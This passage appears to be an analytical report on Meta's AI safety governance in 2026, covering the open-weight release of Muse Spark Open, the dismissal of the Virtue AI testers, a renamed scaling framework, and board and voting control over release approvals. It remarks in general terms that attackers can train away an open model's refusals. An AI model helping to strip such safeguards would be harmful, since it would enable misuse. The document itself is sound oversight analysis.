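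According to the passage of the card that Lambert quotes, the extra training was meant to make the model more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails", meaning without the filters and monitoring that surround Muse Spark in Meta's own products. Meta still recommends that developers add their own guardrails. These measures are useful to a company that downloads the model and puts it in a customer-service tool, where the danger is a user who types something malicious. But Meta doesn't claim in the passage that the training would withstand a deliberate attempt to remove it. The release also came with ready-made software for further training, as PyTorch described. Legitimate developers need that software, and a determined attacker could have managed without it, but it makes retraining easier for both.

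The April rating makes the October decision hard to understand. The first Muse Spark had got below the high threshold only with its safeguards on. Version 1.2 is two updates newer. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes the first of those updates as an improvement in a variety of domains, so version 1.2 probably isn't less capable than the original. With open weights, Meta can't count on refusals or monitoring. Something else must have brought the model within the release thresholds, and there are at least three possibilities:

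- Meta weakened the model's dangerous knowledge, so that removing its refusals reveals less.
- The new safety training held up when Meta's own testers tried to undo it.
- The renamed framework applies a different standard, perhaps one that gives more weight to what attackers can already download.

The first explanation would be the most reassuring. The second would be an impressive technical result, because safety training in earlier open models has generally been easy to undo. If the third is correct, the model may be as dangerous as before and only its rating has changed. Meta didn't say in the announcement which explanation applied.

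A full evaluation report should settle it. On October 15 Meta promised to publish one "soon", but whether it has done so is unconfirmed. The full report on the first Muse Spark was also dated after the launch, but Meta could have withdrawn that model if a reader had found a serious mistake. People will have had copies of Muse Spark Open for weeks or months by the time anyone can check the full evidence for it, and Meta can't withdraw those copies.

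Independent results so far measure how capable the model is. Mousicos (2026), in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China*, reported a score of 39 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of several Western open models and behind the Chinese models Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, and GLM, from Z.ai. Meta compared its model more favorably, claiming that it matched and sometimes beat leading Chinese developers' models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). No known outside test measures how well the new safety training resists removal, or how much the altered model would help someone trying to make a weapon.

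Such tests no longer require Meta's permission, which is an advantage of open weights. A university group with enough computing power can read all of Muse Spark Open's reasoning without the cooperation that Apollo Research needed for the first Muse Spark, and can also examine the model's internals.

### Was it right to open this model?

The best argument for releasing Muse Spark Open's weights is that they may add little to what attackers can already get elsewhere. Kimi K3 had been available for three months, and Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that had, until that week, been better than the best Western ones.

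This argument is good but incomplete. A general index is a poor measure of biology knowledge, and a model that ranks lower overall may know more biology than one that ranks higher. The argument also has the same weakness as version 1.1's rising baseline, since many small additions can amount to a large one. Lambert has also found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and ability. If that holds for Muse Spark Open, both its benefits and its misuse will be greater than its rank suggests.

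Releasing weights has substantial benefits. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending private records to Meta. Mousicos also noted that open models tend to be cheaper. Meta's inability to recall released weights is a serious problem for safety, but it protects these users because Meta can't shut the model down or change it overnight. They have reason to value that protection after what happened to the developers who had built on Llama.

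Meta's license limited some of these benefits. Lambert explained that companies must display "Built with Muse" on their products, follow an acceptable-use policy and negotiate a separate license if they earn more than $20 million a month. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on those outputs. This rule is odd because Meta's chief executive had defended learning from "anything you can observe" two months earlier. Lambert expects many users to ignore the license and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. The license is almost worthless as a safeguard against weapons or hacking, because people planning serious crimes don't worry about violating it.

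Wang's main public argument was that he expects most of the world's AI to run on open models and wants those models to be American. Kitson reported that Wang also expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes this because they would be adopting its principles. Wang may be partly right, since a model's behavior can persist in whatever people build from it. But a Chinese developer can train out the principles and keep the abilities, just as an attacker can train out the refusals. Zuckerberg's essay supports export controls on chips to slow foreign laboratories down. Giving those laboratories a strong free model works against that aim, though less so because they already have better ones.

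The decision to release Muse Spark Open's weights was probably defensible, mainly because stronger open models already existed. The timing is harder to defend. Meta had waited nine weeks since Zuckerberg's promise and could have waited a few more, until outsiders had the full report and time to check it for mistakes. Kimi K3 would have kept its lead in the meantime, and Meta might have lost some publicity to other Western developers that were about to release open models.

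## May to December 2026: further turnover, a renamed framework and who is responsible now

Version 2 made the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for the framework. Over the following months, Meta hired and then dismissed a group of safety specialists, recruited another executive whose job includes selling AI products, and gave the framework a third name. Alexandr Wang was still Chief AI Officer in mid-October, but the Director's identity is unconfirmed.

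### Layoffs and transfers

Meta reportedly cut about 8,000 jobs across the company in 2026 and moved about 7,000 people into AI teams. Both figures are unconfirmed, and so is any effect on the staff who test models or review risks. If the figures are roughly right, these changes were much larger than the October 2025 cuts of about 600 positions, and more people would have moved into AI work than Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) probably employed at the time of those cuts.

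Transfers can weaken safety work as much as layoffs can. Suppose Meta moves a compliance lawyer who reviews model launches to a team that builds AI agents. Layoff counts would not include her, but her old team would have one fewer reviewer, and she would work for people she used to check. In the "lines of defense" arrangement that Meta described in version 2, she would have moved from the second line to the first.

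There is no evidence that Meta did, but the totals couldn't show it either way because they don't separate people by their previous roles. It would be more useful to know how many people worked on frontier risk testing before and after the changes, and how many worked in the internal governance function that is supposed to review Meta's risk management.

### The Virtue AI hires

In June Meta hired three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that stress-tests AI systems to find weaknesses before attackers do. The three, reportedly Dawn Song, Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo, joined MSL. They were to improve Meta's internal testing and make its models safer, according to *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), which drew on a report by Axios.

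Their reporting line is unconfirmed. If they worked for the Director of Alignment and Risk, Meta was strengthening the team that version 2 had made responsible for testing. If they worked for Wang or a product executive, Meta had a second group of testers outside the Director's control, and somebody would have had to decide whose results counted when the groups disagreed.

Meta had commercial and political reasons to want such people that month. The US government had just restricted Anthropic from supplying its newest models to foreign nationals, and Hutchinson linked the order to fears that the models would help with cyberattacks. Meta was about to sell powerful models of its own and could expect similar questions. The White House was also pressing Meta to submit its models for a voluntary government review of their abilities and vulnerabilities. On June 24, one day before the Virtue AI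 hires became public, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that OpenAI, Google and others were already taking part.

At least one of the founders, Song, probably had a broader job than stress-testing. Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, introduced her on June 29 as Meta's new vice president of AI research. Song said in the interview that the goal was not to replace people, and that the next frontier was agents that do "economically valuable" work. She thought many benchmarks were irrelevant to companies struggling to show a return on their AI spending. These are the concerns of someone setting a research agenda. It is unconfirmed whether her post included authority over FAIR, which Rob Fergus ran in 2025.

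The arrangement was over by October 2, only 14 weeks after the hiring became public. In *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026), Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company was letting the Virtue AI hires go because of clashing work styles. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," he said, adding that MSL remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

"Work styles" could mean several things. The founders had run their own company and may have disliked working inside a very large one, which is common after this kind of hire and would have nothing to do with safety. They might also have disagreed with Meta about how long a test should take or who should see the results, though nothing public supports this explanation. Stone was giving the company's side of a dismissal.

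Gold took the departures as a sign that Meta was still working out its approach to AI safety. That seems right, although the timing is more worrying than the dismissals themselves. Meta launched Muse Wonder ten days later and published the weights of Muse Spark Open three days after that, so testing for both models must have been under way while the Virtue AI group was still at Meta or leaving. If its members were running any of those tests, somebody had to take them over in the last weeks before two major releases.

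Meta still had its main testing team, which was there before the founders arrived. In July, Meta credited the evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1 to the same Preparedness, Red Teaming and Alignment team and AI security team that had written the April report on the original model. The dismissals therefore didn't end Meta's testing, but Meta lost people it had hired specifically to improve it and has not publicly named replacements.

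Meta might have gained more by hiring Virtue AI as a contractor, as it did with Apollo Research and Irregular to test the first Muse Spark. The start-up had previously worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, so it was used to examining other organizations' systems. An outside firm with several clients can risk displeasing one of them more easily than a founder who has become an employee can risk displeasing the boss. Differences in work style also matter less when the two sides don't share an office.

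Song probably left with the others, since Stone's statement covered the employees hired from Virtue AI, but her departure is unconfirmed. If she did leave, Meta's head of AI research changed again, after Joelle Pineau left in 2025 and Yann LeCun left at the end of that year.

### Executives with something to sell

On September 28 Meta (2026) started Meta Enterprise Platform, a business to help companies use AI. Chirantan "CJ" Desai was to join as Chief Enterprise Platform Officer and run it. Under version 2, the relevant research or product teams review a model's remaining risk before release, so Desai's staff could now help review any model they plan to sell. It is not public whether they do.

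Wang has been under more direct pressure. He and Mark Zuckerberg described it on a podcast in October, as recounted in *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026). Zuckerberg recalled that, late in 2025, he discussed an investment of $100 billion or $200 billion and asked Wang whether he was sure it would work. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, took Wang aside several times at an executive gathering to tell him that "this model has to work" and that failure would be very bad for the company financially. Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 was nearly double the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025.

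Li was talking about whether the model would be good, and nobody has suggested that she asked Wang to skip a test. A chief financial officer should warn colleagues about a bet of that size, but Wang would later decide whether to approve the models. Although every executive at an AI company knows that delays are expensive, Wang had heard it repeatedly, in person, from the colleague who would have to explain the loss to investors. An approver who did not run the laboratory would have found it easier to ignore Li's warnings.

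Wang's approach to staffing may also affect safety work. Two days after his first long call with Zuckerberg, in April 2025, he sent a memo on how he would rebuild Meta's AI teams. As Zuckerberg remembered it, the first principle was that Meta didn't need many people, only very good ones. A small, very good team may well be the best way to train a model, but safety testing has less to gain from a small staff because it covers several unrelated fields, and even a brilliant computer security specialist can't do a virologist's work.

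### A third name for the framework

When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on October 15, it cited a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". In July it had still called its rules the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so the new name came into use in the 14 weeks between. The exact date is unconfirmed, as is how much Meta changed besides the title, if anything.

The table compares the main clauses on responsibility and reporting in version 2 with the October announcement. Most gaps in the right-hand column mean little, because Meta's short launch post had only three paragraphs on safety.

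| Subject | Version 2, April 2026 | Muse Spark Open announcement, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a release | The Chief AI Officer, although one clause allows either officer | No name or post |
| Rating the risk | Both officers, after tests without safeguards | No rating |
| Condition for release | Safeguards must bring a high or critical risk down to moderate or lower | The model "met the thresholds" for release |
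| Locking down a critical model's weights | Overseen by the Chief AI Officer "and/or" the Director | Nothing |
| Public report | Timely for each release, with a prompt update if a closed model becomes open | Model card at launch, full report "soon" |
| Risks from Meta's own use of its models | Regular assessments, with summaries for the authorities "as appropriate" | Nothing |
| Reports of violations | To both officers and the internal governance function | Nothing |

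Two of these clauses in version 2 needed correction. They conflicted on whether the Director alone can approve a release. The clause on critical models was also unclear about who was responsible, because "and/or" meant that either officer could assume the other was restricting access. A revision would have been a good opportunity to correct both problems, and they would be the first thing to check in the new text.

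On August 10, in the middle of the period when the framework's name changed, Zuckerberg promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. Under version 2, Wang and the Director had to confirm any new version of the framework. If the thresholds changed too, Wang and the Director may have rewritten the standard before judging a model Zuckerberg had already promised. That would not prove they relaxed it, because they might have made it stricter for open weights, which would fit the additional safety training Meta gave the model.

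If California's SB 53 applies to Meta and the company made a material change to its framework, it had 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. Those reasons would show what changed. If Meta published none, that would suggest it regarded the change as minor.

Perhaps Meta only wanted the title to match the division's name. Even that could matter a little, because a Meta-wide framework binds anyone who releases a model, including Desai's new business, while one that belongs to MSL might appear to bind only MSL.

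Under another clause in version 2, Meta presumes that a "non-material" modification to a model, such as minor further training or a new tool, inherits the original's risk rating. This is sensible, since repeating every test after each small update would waste months. But the clause became more important as releases sped up. Meta released three updates to Muse Spark between July and early September, and seemingly small changes can add up to a large one, so someone has to decide when the total has become material.

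Meta seems to have handled the first update, Muse Spark 1.1, properly. The model was available to outside developers and could call their tools, and version 2 requires a new report for this kind of change if it materially increases a model's dangerous abilities. Meta published an evaluation covering all the framework's risk areas. Muse Wonder more clearly requires a report, because Meta built it on a larger base model, and a frontier model trained from scratch always requires one.

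### Promises of outside and board oversight

Concentrated power is a central theme of Zuckerberg's August essay on superintelligence. In it, Meta offers a "balance of power as the foundation of safety", and Zuckerberg rejects the view that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. He writes that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has worked badly in the past. He also objects to letting a small set of experts decide what is best for humanity, and would rather give everyone a capable AI that they direct themselves.

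This argument is about society, and Meta has acted on part of it by offering free products and publishing the weights of some models. It doesn't transfer easily to decisions about releasing models. Giving a billion people a capable assistant spreads the benefits of AI, but it gives them no say in whether Meta publishes the weights of its next model. A very small group at Meta decides this for everyone, and its members may not have to agree with one another. If absolute power is a bad basis for safety in society, it is also a bad one inside the company.

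Zuckerberg has also reportedly proposed a role for independent directors, meaning board members with no significant ties to the company. What they would do, and whether Meta has put the idea into effect, is unconfirmed. Directors who receive a summary once a year can comment on the company's general approach. But to act as a check on the person who approves a release, they would need to see the risk rating and test results beforehand, have their own experts, and be able to delay the launch.

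Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta made a more specific promise to the White House by signing President Trump's voluntary accord on superintelligence, along with Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits and scrutiny by their boards. At the White House, Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. The administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

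If Meta carries this out, it would fill the biggest gap in version 2, the lack of a clear check on the approver. But the auditors could repeat the mistake of the Nimrod team's auditors by confirming only that every model has a preparedness report. It would be better for them to pick one release, read the raw test results, and check whether the rating followed from them and who approved it. No audit of Meta under the accord has been confirmed.

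The government review that the White House wanted Meta to join in June would be a different kind of check, because officials would test the models themselves. Whether Meta signed the agreement to take part is unconfirmed. The agreement was voluntary, so officials could presumably advise against a release but not forbid one.

### What Zuckerberg's votes mean for the board

Meta's share structure limits any check that relies on its board. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten, and Zuckerberg controls nearly all of the Class B shares. In early 2025 there were roughly 2.2 billion Class A shares and 340 million Class B shares, so the Class B shares carried about 3.4 billion of 5.6 billion votes, or 61%. That percentage shifts a little from year to year. Zuckerberg therefore owns less than a seventh of the company but can decide ordinary shareholder votes on his own, including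 the election of every director.

Suppose Meta gave a committee of independent directors the power to block a frontier release. Wang approves a model, the committee objects because the biology tests look weak, and Zuckerberg sides with Wang. The committee can delay the launch, but if Zuckerberg can't persuade its members, he has the votes to replace them with people who agree with him. Knowing this may discourage the directors from objecting to anything less than a disaster. They would depend on his votes to keep their seats even if they were independent in the usual sense of having no business ties to Meta.

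A committee like that would still be worth having, though it would do more to alert people to a dangerous release than to prevent one. Replacing directors over a safety dispute would take time and attract reporters, regulators and lawsuits. Even a few weeks' delay is valuable for open weights, because releasing them is the only step Meta can't undo.

Meta could strengthen the protection by requiring two thirds of the votes to remove a committee member. Zuckerberg has 61%, so he would need support from other shareholders. Repealing the rule would also have to take two thirds, since otherwise he could repeal it with a simple majority and then remove the member. A regulator can also impose a protection that Zuckerberg can't vote to repeal, as the Federal Trade Commission did when it made the removal of Meta's chief privacy officer for product depend on the board's privacy committee.

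Zuckerberg's control has one advantage for safety. He could cancel a model after spending tens of billions of dollars on it without having to worry, as most chief executives would, about being fired. Witman noted that investors had flinched at each increase in Meta's planned spending, and Zuckerberg kept increasing it. He could ignore them just as easily to stop a dangerous release. But that protects the public only as long as his judgment is good, and nobody at the company can overrule him if it isn't.

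### Who holds the four jobs in December 2026

The table below gives the best available answer. "Stated" means Meta published the information, "reported" means the press did, and "inferred" means it follows from other evidence. All four rows also depend on the inference that the renamed framework kept the assignments in version 2.

| Job | Post | Person | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | The Director of Alignment and Risk prepares changes; the Director and the Chief AI Officer confirm them | Director unconfirmed; Alexandr Wang is Chief AI Officer | Posts stated by Meta; Wang reported by Witman |
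| Running the tests | The Director, with MSL's testing and AI security teams | Director unconfirmed | Director's duty and the teams stated by Meta and Meta; that the teams answer to the Director is inferred |
| Approving the release | Chief AI Officer | Alexandr Wang | Post stated by Meta; Wang reported by Witman; his approval of particular models inferred |
| Checking the approver | Internal governance function and the board | No individual known | Stated by Meta in general terms; any check on a particular release unconfirmed |

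The third row is the most certain. Wang has held the title since June 2025, and Witman still identified him as Chief AI Officer and head of MSL on October 17, 2026. He very probably approved Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open personally, because version 2 required his approval and he announced or defended both decisions in public. Zuckerberg's responsibility is harder to determine. He has no formal role in approvals under version 2, but he can replace Wang, and he promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 before Meta announced that the model had met its thresholds.

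The most important name still missing is the Director's. Summer Yue is a reasonable guess, because she joined MSL to work on safety and alignment and was the contact for the April report on Muse Spark. But the contact for the July report was Nathaniel Li. Being listed as a contact doesn't show that either was appointed Director, because companies often list whoever can best answer technical questions. The Director could also be someone who appears in neither report.

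Meta has published the post without naming who holds it, so outsiders still have part of the problem they had in 2025. They might not notice if the Director resigned tomorrow or if the post had been empty since the summer, and Meta would not have to change the framework in either case. Meta could solve this by having both officers sign and date each preparedness report. This would take almost no effort, and every release would show whether both posts were filled.

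Who these two officers are may soon matter more. The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reported in late November that Meta's AI chief expected the next year to be critical and described systems that would surpass the best human scientists. If that forecast is even partly right, the officers will have to rate models much more dangerous than the first Muse Spark.
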